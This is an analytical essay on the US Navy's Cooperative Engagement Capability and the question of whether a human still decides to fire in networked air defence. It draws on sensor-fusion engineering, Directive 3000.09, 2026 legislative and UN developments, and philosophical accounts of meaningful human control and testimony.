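# Whether a human still decides to engage in networked naval air defence

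## How one engagement is divided among ships and aircraft

Networked naval air defence protects a group of warships against aircraft and missiles, using sensors and weapons on different ships and aircraft that share data by radio. In the older arrangement, a ship's crew searched with its own radar and fired its own missiles at the targets that radar detected. In a network, the radar data may come from an aircraft thirty miles away, the missile may come from a ship whose own radar never detected the target, and another unit may guide the missile over the last part of its flight.

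The best-documented network of this sort is the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which shares raw radar measurements between units so that each can compute the same picture of the sky. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University (APL) conceived it in the early 1970s and tested a prototype at sea in 1990, according to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an unsigned article in the laboratory's own journal. APL staff also wrote much of the public technical literature on CEC, so its reports of how well the system works are not fully independent. Still, the Navy's operational test force passed the shipboard version without conditions in 2001, according to Grant (2002) in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control*. The US Navy fact sheet *CEC* (2021) lists 111 platforms with the equipment. Aircraft carriers, E-2 Hawkeye radar aircraft, Marine Corps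 ground units and some cruisers and destroyers have it, according to Kunstmann (2025) in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*.

Engagements are divided this way mostly because of geography. A missile that skims the waves stays under a ship's radar horizon until late in its flight. The problem is worse near a coast, where cliffs block the view, rough ground produces false echoes, and airliners appear among the other contacts. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* assumes an allied force with more than 50 sensors, each with a somewhat different view, and 20 to 30 missile launchers, spread over thousands of square miles, so the radar with the best view of a target may well be on a different ship from the missile best placed to hit it.

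An officer aboard the firing ship (the ship that launches the interceptor) normally still gives permission to fire. But that officer may be looking at a picture that software merged from half a dozen radars, most on other ships. People who have thought hard about it disagree about whether the officer decides to engage or only consents to something already settled elsewhere, partly because they have different engagements in mind. A real example therefore helps.

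In June 1994, off Puerto Rico, two US cruisers carried out the first engagement based on remote data. One fired at a target drone using radar data from the other. Testers had put the firing ship in a non-reporting mode so that the engagement had to rely on the other ship's radar.

### The room, the officers and the rules

A warship's crew fights an air battle from the combat information centre, a room of consoles where they watch the air picture and control the ship's weapons. The captain is responsible for what the ship fires at. Because the captain cannot always be there, a tactical action officer in the room acts on the captain's behalf. The authorising officer is whichever of them gives permission to fire.

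They watch a set of tracks. A track is the combat system's running estimate of where one object is and how it is moving, usually with an identity label such as friendly, neutral or hostile. Part of the label comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply proves much less, since airliners don't carry military codes and transponders fail. CEC shares only radar and IFF data, so, as Grant points out, many threat aircraft are identified by inference, because they are not known friends and are flying in a suspicious way.

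The cruisers in the 1994 test carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missile launchers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system designed to run "from detection to kill", with a radar that can search, track and guide missiles at the same time and can track more than 100 targets. Crews steer the automation with if-then rules that they type in at a console. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements, and *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, explains how they work. The "if" part can test a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, current identity and IFF response, as well as whether it is inbound, how close it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under it. In an invented example, a statement might label an air track hostile if it is closing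 on the ship above a set speed, is inside a set range, and gives no IFF reply. Crews write the statements before a deployment, based on what they know of the threats in the region, and should rewrite them when the ship moves to another region.

Settings determine how much of the work the crew leaves to the rules. *Future Integrated Fire Control* (Young 2005), a conference paper by an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, distinguishes three levels of automation. In manual operation, people choose the target and the weapon. In semi-automatic operation, software recommends an action and people decide whether to take it. In automatic operation, the software assigns the weapons and sensors directly, and the crew has only command by negation, meaning an action goes ahead unless somebody forbids it.

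The difference between the last two is easiest to see in a simpler weapon, the US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, which protects bases on land. Its radars and computers find the incoming round, track it and aim. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, quotes an operator who describes the human part as checking that the target really is a rocket or mortar round, checking that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and pressing a button. The system does not fire unless someone presses it. The report adds that at least 30 countries have broadly similar defensive weapons with a mode in which the system fires without a button press, while a person watches and can intervene.

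Aegis also has a mode in which it can detect an object, classify it, choose a weapon and launch without human action. According to Montgomery, the Navy instead deliberately requires human action just before firing, partly by writing the doctrine statements to stop at that point and partly through a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. The combat systems operators Montgomery interviewed assumed that a human should decide whether to use lethal force, and that this human should be the captain, whatever else the captain may delegate to the tactical action officer.

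### From several radars to one track

All of that would hold for a ship fighting alone. CEC changes where the track comes from.

What a radar delivers is a stream of echoes strong enough to cross a threshold. Each has a range, a direction and a time, and nothing that marks it as the same object the radar picked up two seconds earlier. "Anonymous" is the word that Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, uses for them; Bath led the APL group that developed CEC's sensor-netting algorithms. Software makes a track out of these detections by going round a loop. It groups a new detection with older ones that seem to belong to the same object (association), corrects its estimate of that object's position and velocity (filtering), and projects the estimate forward to the time of the next look (prediction). The correction has a simple form:

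new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Suppose the prediction puts an aircraft at 20.0 miles and the radar measures 19.8. If the gain, K, is 0.5, the estimate moves to 19.9. A higher gain follows a turning target more closely but lets through more of the radar's random error, so the designer has to compromise. The remaining error gives each track a region of uncertainty, a volume that should contain the real object 99 per cent of the time. A new detection can join a track only if its own region of uncertainty overlaps the track's. The regions need to be small because a large one can take in a detection from a nearby aircraft, and two tracks can then swap aircraft while keeping their old identity labels.

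More radars make the regions smaller, but how much smaller depends on what the ships send one another. Older military data links such as Link 11 and Link 16 carry finished tracks. The units settle on whose track of an object is the best, and only that unit transmits it. CEC carries the measurements themselves, and Bath shows why that is better against anything that can manoeuvre. Two similar radars feeding one filter give it twice as many looks. The lag behind a turning target grows with the square of the time between looks, so halving the time cuts the lag to a quarter. Merging two finished tracks does nothing of the kind directly, because each had its own filter running at the old rate. Measurements are also cheaper to send, at six numbers a message against 33 for a track with a full account of its errors, and a ship can therefore send them more often. (For something like a spent missile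 part coasting above the atmosphere, which cannot turn, Bath finds the two methods about equal when the messages are the same length.)

Combining radars in different places also locates a target more precisely. A good naval radar can measure range to within about 20 feet, but no antenna that fits on a ship or aircraft measures angle nearly as finely, so each measurement places the target somewhere within a thin, wide disc. The discs from two radars looking from well-separated directions cross, and the overlap can shrink the region of uncertainty by a factor of ten or more.

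*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes a procedure that starts when a ship's radar has at least a tentative track on a new object. The radar's measurements (range, bearing, elevation and sometimes Doppler, which gives speed towards or away from the radar) go to a dedicated computer, the Cooperative Engagement Processor, which sends them by radio to every other unit's processor. The radio link uses narrow steerable beams between pairs of units. Each unit works out the transmission schedule for itself, and caesium clocks keep the network synchronised to within microseconds. The link has to be quick because the receiving ship's weapon computers are meant to treat the data as if they came from a radar a few feet away. Delay also makes tracks less certain. In one of Bath's examples, increasing the time a track must coast, or continue without new measurements, from 2 seconds to 14 makes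 the region of uncertainty about three times as large, or five times with more accurate radars.

The receiving processor must then convert the measurements to its own coordinates. Two ships' estimates of their positions and antenna directions are never perfectly consistent, and an error too small to matter on one ship will make a single aircraft look like two when the data are combined. To correct this, the processor compares the local and remote measurements, calculates the misalignment and removes it, a process engineers call gridlock. All the later steps depend on this correction. If the remaining biases are larger than the regions of uncertainty, Bath concedes, it can be better to let each radar form its own track and match the tracks later.

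Once the measurements are aligned, the software combines them into one composite track, weighting each by its accuracy. In the standard statistical method, the weight is proportional to the inverse square of the error, so a radar with a tenth of another's error counts a hundred times as much. The software also includes IFF replies as measurements. Additional rules apply to the identity label, and a designated ship, the net control unit, can enter them once for the whole network.

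Each ship and aircraft does this merging itself, running the same algorithms on the same incoming data and arriving at the same tracks with the same track numbers. There is no central computer, and units don't send each other the composite track. In the 1994 equipment, this took 30 microprocessors per ship, because every unit needed about as much computing capacity as the combat systems of a whole battle force. The phrase "another ship's track" is therefore slightly misleading, because a computer on the authorising officer's own ship produces the composite track the officer sees, even if all the measurements came from elsewhere.

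The crew has little to do in this process. An operator on the net control unit selects "net start" from a menu, and the network then finds its members, routes around broken connections and maintains the tracks. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* presents it as an advantage that no ship needs an extra operator and that engaging on another ship's data is "essentially transparent" to the people at the consoles, in the engineering sense that they need not notice it.

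### Eight functions and where they happen

Tracking is only part of a shot. Young breaks an engagement into eight functions, worded loosely enough to fit most air defence weapons:

1. Observation. A sensor picks up an object and measures it.
2. Tracking and identification. The measurements yield a track and an assessment of the object's identity and intent.
3. Fire-control-quality data. The system obtains data on the target accurate and fresh enough to guide a missile, which may mean redirecting a radar or finding more room on a data link.
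4. Launch decision. This takes in evaluating the threat, working out whether a weapon can reach it, choosing the shooter, and choosing the sensors to support the shot.
5. Guidance calculation. A computer works out how the interceptor must fly.
6. Engagement control. Somebody or something manages the missile, sensors and links during the engagement, checks that the data stay good enough, and ends the engagement if necessary.
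7. Guidance relay. A sensor or radio link passes corrections to the interceptor in flight.
8. Target illumination. A radar beam lights up the target so that the interceptor can home on the reflection.

On a ship fighting alone all eight happen aboard. In a network they can come apart, and Young names the main ways.

In launch on remote, the firing ship launches on another unit's data before its own radar has the target, but that radar must then find the target in time to guide the missile. In engage on remote, remote data support the whole engagement, and the firing ship may never detect the target. CEC offers this capability in service. *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Alexander, 2018), a Navy programme briefing, lists the engagement of targets that a ship's own sensors do not hold among the system's benefits. Remote units can also do more than this. *Mountain Top* (1997), on a set of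 cruise missile defence trials, describes a scheme in which networked aircraft track the target and provide the final illumination, while units at sea or on land launch the interceptor.

In forward pass, the firing ship launches the missile and then hands control of it in flight to another unit better placed to complete the engagement. In remote fire, one unit decides to launch a missile carried by another, and either unit may then control the engagement.

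Young's table shows where each function is performed. "Local" means on the unit that carries the missile, and "either" means that the variant works whether the function is performed there or elsewhere.

| Function | Launch on remote | Engage on remote | Forward pass | Remote fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | remote | remote | either | remote |
| Tracking and identification | remote | remote | either | remote |
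| Fire-control-quality data | remote, then local | remote | either | remote |
| Launch decision | local | local | local | remote |
| Guidance calculation | local | local | either | either |
| Engagement control | local | local | local and remote | either |
| Guidance relay | local | either | either | either |
| Target illumination | local | either | either | either |

As the fourth row shows, the launch decision leaves the firing ship only in remote fire. In the other three variants it stays, even though data, guidance and illumination can all move to other units. Young gives two reasons for keeping it on the ship. Waiting for a central command post to answer may take more time than an incoming missile allows, and leaving launch decisions to the individual unit is "a long-standing tradition". Under her design principles, the officer in charge of a ship should always be able to override what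 the software assigns to that ship's weapons and sensors, and in many cases should have to approve those assignments, including launches.

Ending an engagement is part of engagement control, which moves to another unit after launch in a forward pass. The officer who ordered the shot may then depend on somebody else to call it off, a detail not shown in the fourth row.

"Local" in the table also refers only to the ship where a function happens, whether a person or a computer performs it. A launch decision can be entirely local and entirely automatic. The more ambitious half of Young's paper, which proposes a system not yet in service, illustrates the difference between where a decision is made and who or what makes it. Every unit would run the same decision software on the same picture and reach the same conclusion about which ship should fire, which radar should support it and who should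 take over the missile after launch. Each captain would keep authority over the ship's own weapons, but would use it on a recommendation that every other captain in the force had also received. Part of this proposal predates her paper. CEC's designers planned for automated engagement recommendations in the mid-1990s, and the National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) described launches at unseen targets using shared tracking and shared algorithms for matching weapons to targets.

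### The 1994 engagement, function by function

The Navy had assigned a whole carrier battle group to the tests. Five ships carried CEC: an aircraft carrier, two Aegis cruisers, an older destroyer and an amphibious assault ship. A patrol aircraft had tested the network's air relay that spring. Drones took off from Puerto Rico, flew east and turned back towards the ships. In most scenarios they then dropped to just above the sea, sometimes behind aircraft that jammed the ships' radars. For the first engagement on remote data, the testers chose an easier target, a drone at high altitude.

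*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes an engagement in which one cruiser's radar observed the drone and the processors on all the ships computed the same composite track. When one cruiser ordered the engagement, the other cruiser's radar immediately and automatically began to update the track more often, to give the missile better data. The paper's text and a caption differ on which cruiser fired, but the division of labour is clear enough. In engagements of this type, the firing ship launched the missile, steered it in mid-flight and pointed its own illuminating beam at the target, all using data from another ship's radar.

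It is harder to tell who or what made the identification. A display from the start of one of the June firings shows most aircraft as "unknown assumed friendly", as the identification rules for that scenario prescribed. The drone appears as "unknown assumed enemy", a label the intended firing ship gave it just after its launch, based on the composite data and the rules. The article does not specify whether a sailor weighed the data and chose the label or a doctrine statement matched and applied it. It attributes the order to engage to a ship, without mentioning anyone aboard.

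That hardly mattered to the engineers, who wanted to know whether the data were good enough. In the later and much harder shots, at sea-skimming drones behind heavy jamming, almost all the missiles came within lethal distance. Everyone on the range also knew that the target was a drone, so no officer had to consider whether the track might be an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The firings are therefore strong evidence about the network but almost none about officers' judgement.

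In an operational engagement, with people aboard the aircraft and no range schedule, people would act at several points in the same sequence. A crew writes the doctrine statements, perhaps weeks earlier. An operator on another ship starts the network. Someone may change an identity label or let it stand. An officer turns the key that enables the launchers, and an officer gives the order or approves the one that the software has prepared. The radars, processors and links do the rest, and most of that work would continue unchanged if nobody were watching. Even the launch decision, where human choice seems most natural, is by Young's definition a list of smaller tasks (evaluate the threat, check the reach, pick the shooter, pick the sensors), and software can do each of them. At which of these steps, if any, does a person decide?

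## What counts as a human decision in policy and theory

Whether a human still decides to engage depends on how much a person must do for it to count as deciding, and officials, campaigners and philosophers have set different standards. The US Defense Department's standard matters most for CEC because it applies to the ships that carry the equipment.

### The American definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, sets the rule. It covers automation in weapons with or without artificial intelligence, so it applies to a doctrine statement typed in at a console as much as to a neural network.

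The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

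A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, brings them to an operator's attention, ranks those already selected, times the shot and guides the missile, provided that an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. A ship could therefore automate most of Young's eight functions, including much of the work that goes into the launch decision, and still have a semi-autonomous weapon.

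Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a model of aircraft does not. So a crew that enters a doctrine statement to engage any fast inbound track without an IFF reply has described a class of targets without selecting a specific target or group. If the ship then fires on that rule alone, it is operating as an autonomous weapon.

An Aegis ship can operate autonomously or semi-autonomously. It is awkward to classify because autonomy is defined by what a weapon can do, while semi-autonomy is defined by what its owner intends. Just Security, a law and policy site, observed in July 2026 that some weapons able to act autonomously are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. That fits the Navy's practice of keeping Aegis out of its automatic mode.

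Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and senior approval again before fielding. Weapons that warships use to defend themselves mostly do not, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that provide local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, including "onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel". The exemption is for "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and the drafters did not specify how to treat an aircraft with people in it. The term "local defense" also seems a poor fit for a shot meant to reach past the firing ship's horizon. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply.

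### Which operator?

The 2012 edition of the directive referred to "a human operator". The 2023 edition dropped the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but still defines an operator as a person "who operates a platform or weapon system". On a ship fighting alone, it hardly matters which person that is, because everyone who fits this definition works in the same room for the same captain. In a network, several people on different ships fit it. One runs the radar on the sensing platform. Another, on the net control unit, enters the identity rules for the whole force. A third, on the firing ship, can change a track's label, and the tactical action officer on that ship approves the launch.

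The definition of target selection, "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for ...", narrows this down but needs interpretation. Selection must mean choosing a particular track to shoot at, because the directive lists identifying potential targets among the jobs that software may do in a semi-autonomous weapon. Naval crews normally use "identification" for labelling a track, and under that meaning the selector would often be a doctrine statement or a sailor on another ship. In an engage-on-remote shot, the authorising officer on the firing ship chooses the target, if anyone does. In remote fire, somebody elsewhere would choose it, which the definitions allow because they require "an operator" and not the operator of the ship that carries the missile.

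The definitions leave open how much the operator has to do to select a target. An officer who searches the display and picks out a threat has selected one, but an officer who accepts the only target the software put forward has apparently done so too.

The phrase "weapon system" leaves a similar gap. If it means the missile, the launcher and the fire-control computers on one ship, then it excludes the remote radar and the identity rules from the net control unit, and the directive's demands on the weapon do not obviously apply to them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software chain that merges sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, the merging of tracks is part of the weapon, so an officer would have to understand it as well as the launcher.

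### The directive under revision

The wording of Directive 3000.09 may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities"; the phrase "human judgment" does not appear. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

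Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, tried to put the 2023 policy into law. The day before the memorandum, he introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the Senate Armed Services Committee then added an amendment by Kelly to the annual defence bill and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. They write that the amendment would effectively override the president's order if it survived. Kelly voted against the bill, citing its cost and a lack of transparency.

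The committee approved a bill that mostly follows a separate one by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It keeps the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon had never clearly defined, and lists what the standard requires in practice. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene or terminate, and fall back on manual control. They must get adequate monitoring data, and the system must record the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could matter a good deal to someone investigating a shot based on another ship's radar. The approved bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it does little to restrain automation.

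The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July, Speaker Mike Johnson announced in *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). It is still unclear whether Kelly's language will survive when the two bills are reconciled.

### Judgment or control

Many governments and most campaigners want a rule requiring human control of weapons. The United States has resisted the word "control" for years and asks for human "judgment" instead. There is a real argument for this choice, although "judgment" may at first seem the weaker term.

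In a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons distinguished control over a weapon from judgment over the use of force. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but approve each strike it recommends by reflexively pressing a button, exercising little judgment, if any, over the use of force. A commander, on the other hand, may think hard about where, when and against what to use a homing missile, yet have no control over it after launch.

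This seems right, though incomplete, and it is awkward for the Navy because the Fire Inhibit Switch and the doctrine statements that stop short of firing are controls that can make a person act before a launch without ensuring that the person thinks first.

Judgment can't be observed directly. An inspector can test whether a switch disables the launchers, but a log of button presses looks the same whether the officer weighed the track or simply accepted the recommendation. The word "appropriate" loosens the standard further. In the American view, the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon, so very little might be appropriate for a ship seconds from being hit. Directive 3000.09 is also mainly a rule about design. Weapons must *allow* commanders and operators to exercise judgment, through displays that trained people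 can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Whether they do exercise it is left to training and to the directive's general duty of "appropriate care", which applies to people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. The Senate draft, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), would go a step further by prohibiting the application of lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

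### Meaningful human control

People who prefer "control" have mostly accepted the point about reflexive button-pressing and included it in their own term, meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over every individual attack. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed it in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding what is going on, does not have real control.

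From this they derived four requirements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, how the weapon works and the circumstances in which it will be used. A human must act in good time and have a chance to intervene. Somebody must be accountable. They also insist on control over "each attack", which is harder to apply at sea than on land. If eight missiles approach a ship within a minute, the crew might reasonably see one attack to repel or eight targets to judge. The standard will be easy to meet if they treat the missiles as one attack, and nearly impossible if they must judge each missile separately.

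Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre came at the phrase from closer to the Pentagon. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz later ran the office that revised it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) they looked at how people already use weapons and drew out three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
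- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the operators have trained on it, so that they can control it effectively.

This standard is less demanding than Roff and Moyes's, because the information only has to be good enough for a lawful decision. The decision must still be conscious, so an operator who approves engagements by reflex does not meet the standard.

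The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define human control without requiring that a person press a button. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for a whole system of people and machines. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people would hold fire because a target is an airliner, the system's behaviour must change when the target is an airliner. The second, tracing, requires that any outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and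 use who understands what the system can do and sees that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition specifies who must operate the weapon, so a person can meet both from a distance or fail to meet them with a finger on the trigger. The account therefore suits a network, where the last human action is only one of many. It is hard to use as a rule, however, because engineers can build in a launch switch but would need a theory of the relevant moral reasons before they could test whether a combat system tracks those reasons.

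Critics of meaningful human control have two main complaints, that it is too vague and that it amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, and these are in tension. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, noted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase won broad support partly because people could agree on it without agreeing on what it requires. The second complaint is that if control means a person must select each target, no autonomous weapon can satisfy the requirement, since such a weapon by definition selects its own. The automatic modes of defensive weapons already in service would also fail. Horowitz and Scharre had a similar worry, that a standard could be so strict that existing weapons nobody objects to would fail it.

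Supporters can answer the second complaint by letting a person exercise control beforehand, through limits on the targets, area and time in which a weapon may act. But the standard then looks much like "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the first complaint applies again. I don't think vagueness alone is reason enough to reject the standard, since so much of the law of war depends on words like "feasible" and "excessive".

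 Some scholars argue that air defence has already weakened the standard in practice, by teaching everyone to accept a nominal approval as control.

Diplomats have not settled on either "judgement" or "control". The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The draft text their expert group discussed in May 2025 asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. No treaty yet defines how much a human must do before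 an autonomous weapon fires.

### Five questions and one shot

All these standards bundle together things that can come apart when a network divides an engagement. It helps to ask about them separately.

1. **Who authorises the shot?** Directive 3000.09 needs an operator somewhere who selects the target, and the Navy wants a human action just before firing.
2. **What does that person know?** Roff and Moyes require accurate information, and Horowitz and Scharre require enough of it for a lawful decision.
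3. **Does that person pick this target?** A rule about a class of targets does not count as selection under the directive, and approval of a single recommendation apparently does.
4. **Can that person refuse?** The Senate draft requires a means to intervene or terminate, and Roff and Moyes require that there be time to use it.
5. **Who is responsible if the shot is a mistake?** Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for a person anywhere in the chain who understands the system, and this need not be the person who authorised the shot.

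A simple example is an engage-on-remote shot in semi-automatic mode. A cruiser's own radar does not detect the target. Another ship's radar supplies all the measurements for the composite track, which a doctrine statement has labelled "unknown assumed enemy". The cruiser's software recommends a missile, and the tactical action officer approves.

The officer plainly authorises the shot. The officer knows the track's position, course, speed, IFF response and label, but has not seen the target on the ship's own radar. It is debatable whether the officer picks the target, because the software proposed it and the officer agreed. The officer can formally refuse, since nothing launches without approval and the cruiser can still end the engagement after launch. The captain is responsible, although responsibility might also be traced to whoever wrote the doctrine statement.

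The standards start to disagree once the details vary. Suppose in one case that the officer considers the track carefully, but it has swapped aircraft with its neighbour and now follows an airliner under an old label. In another, the track is accurate and the target is a real attacker, but the officer approves by reflex. Applied strictly, the standards come out roughly like this:

| Standard | Careful officer, wrong track | Reflexive officer, accurate track |
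|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: an operator selects the target | met | met |
| US argument: the operator exercises judgment | met | not met |
| Roff and Moyes | not met, as the information is wrong | not met, as the officer lacks awareness |
| Horowitz and Scharre | arguable | not met |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | not met, as the system misses a relevant fact | possibly met |

The American argument and the philosophers' account lead to opposite conclusions in both cases, because the first concerns what goes on in the officer's mind and the second concerns whether the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to what is actually in the sky. The directive's definition of selection does not distinguish between the two cases. An officer can select a target in the official sense and still hit something that nobody intended to shoot at. This happens in the first case, which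 the Pentagon would class as an "unintended engagement", its term for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

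## The view that the firing ship's officers decide

The simplest answer is that the firing ship's officers still decide, and the network has only changed what they know when they do. Someone with authority over the ship's missiles looks at a track, considers whether to shoot, and gives or withholds permission. The Navy acts as if this is true. It wants a human action before each launch, and after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024, the cruiser's captain was blamed.

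The first argument for this view is about authority. Young considered a central command post that would collect all the data, work out the best use of every ship and send out orders, leaving the ships as "dumb" nodes. She preferred to keep the tradition of unit-level command, in which each ship assigns tasks only to its own radars and missiles and its officers can override the software.

Better information also supports the view that the firing ship's officers decide. When a lone ship's radar stops getting echoes from a target, its combat system has to extrapolate the track, and may lose it or confuse it with another. In a network, other ships' measurements can keep the track going. In trials off Virginia in early 1994, ships kept track of aircraft that jamming would have hidden from a single radar, because the jammer could not screen them from every direction. If a threatening track rests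 only on remote data, the combat system can use it to point the ship's own radar at the right patch of sky, and a modern radar may then find the target in one high-powered look. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* also reports that CEC reduced the workload of existing operators in fleet evaluations. An officer with a steadier track and a less busy crew is more likely to judge well, and has less reason to fire early for fear of losing the target.

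Most of this improvement, though, concerns where an object is and how it is moving. It reveals little about who is aboard.

A defender of the view can reply that the network helps only to establish what is out there, which is a different question from whether to fire. The officer still has to weigh the rules of engagement, the friendly aircraft nearby, the number of missiles left and the risk of waiting another ten seconds. The two questions are different, but in air defence the answer to the first often nearly settles the second. Once a track is known to be hostile, fast and inbound, the officer has little left to weigh. So the view depends on whether an officer can take a target's identity from another source and still be the one who decides to shoot at it.

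### Taking another ship's word

Commanders have always relied on reports from lookouts, scouting aircraft and other ships when deciding to fire, and people have still regarded the decision as the commander's rather than the lookout's.

Philosophers who study testimony (what we learn from other people's word) mostly support the captain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute about how much a hearer must do before believing a speaker. Reductionists say the hearer needs positive reasons, from sources other than testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists say we may believe what people tell us unless we have grounds for doubt. Both accept that a hearer can have good grounds for believing something without checking it personally. An authorising officer who has seen composite tracks agree with the ship's own radar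 on hundreds of ordinary days could meet even the reductionists' stricter demand.

But those days are better evidence for some parts of a track than for others. One objection to reductionism in its broadest form is that there are different kinds of testimony. Your friends may be very reliable about what music they like and much less so about politics. Similarly, a track's position and speed come from repeated measurement, while its identity label may come from a missing IFF reply and a rule about suspicious behaviour, so learning to trust the position doesn't teach an officer to trust the label.

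Unlike a display, a person who tells you something also takes responsibility for its truth, according to the assurance view of testimony, which Nickel explains and tests in *Assurance views of testimony*. If a third party challenges your belief, you can refer the challenge to the speaker. Speakers know this, so they have a reason to be careful.

They can also adjust what they say to the hearer's needs. In one of Nickel's examples, Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible, and Serena assures him that they are. If he instead used a device that could read her beliefs, he would learn that she thinks the food is edible, but her standard might be too lax for someone who has just had food poisoning. When she tells him, she can take his standard into account.

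Reading a composite track is more like using Henrik's device. A radar operator who knows that a captain is about to fire will think harder about the word "hostile" than one labelling contacts on a quiet watch. CEC does adapt to the firing ship in one way, by making the remote radar update the track faster after an order to fire, but faster updates do very little to establish whether the label is right.

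A composite track also has no author in the ordinary sense. *What's the point of authors?*, an article on academic authorship, distinguishes several purposes of naming an author, including giving a text a speaker, letting readers judge its credibility and supporting accountability. Nobody can be named for these purposes as the author of a composite track's position, because software computed it and no person asserted it. The track's label can have an author, since a sailor may have entered it or written the rule that produced it, and the officer could in principle ask that sailor about it.

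But the officer has to realise that there is someone to ask. Remote engagement is "essentially transparent" to operators, so an officer may not notice that the data come from another ship, even though the consoles can show which sensors feed a track. By contrast, a captain who hears a lookout shout knows that the report is second-hand and can discount it.

Losing the assurance itself may matter less to the officer than it seems. Critics of the assurance view imagine someone who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend has assured only you, but if you and the eavesdropper know the same things about your friend, it is hard to see why your belief would be better founded. Nickel also grants that a verbal guarantee is worth nothing if the speaker is lying, careless or incompetent.

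The more serious loss is the chance to ask questions such as "How long have you held it?", "Was it on an airway before it turned?" and "Is anything else close to it?" The answers are new evidence, as is a long pause before one. Young wanted software to compute a numerical confidence that an object is a threat. This would restore some of what a hesitant voice conveys, but the software still couldn't answer questions its designers hadn't foreseen.

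The depth sounder may be a better comparison than the lookout. Officers rely on a depth sounder without questioning it because they know how well it works. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, generalizes this idea, arguing that people can have grounds to believe an algorithm's output because the algorithm is reliable, without tracing its inner workings. Much of the debate about algorithms assumes instead that people need transparency, meaning that someone must open up the mechanism and show how it produced the output. (CEC's designers meant almost the opposite by the word.) On Durán's standard, an officer need not understand gridlock or filter gains, and a good record in conditions like the present ones would be enough.

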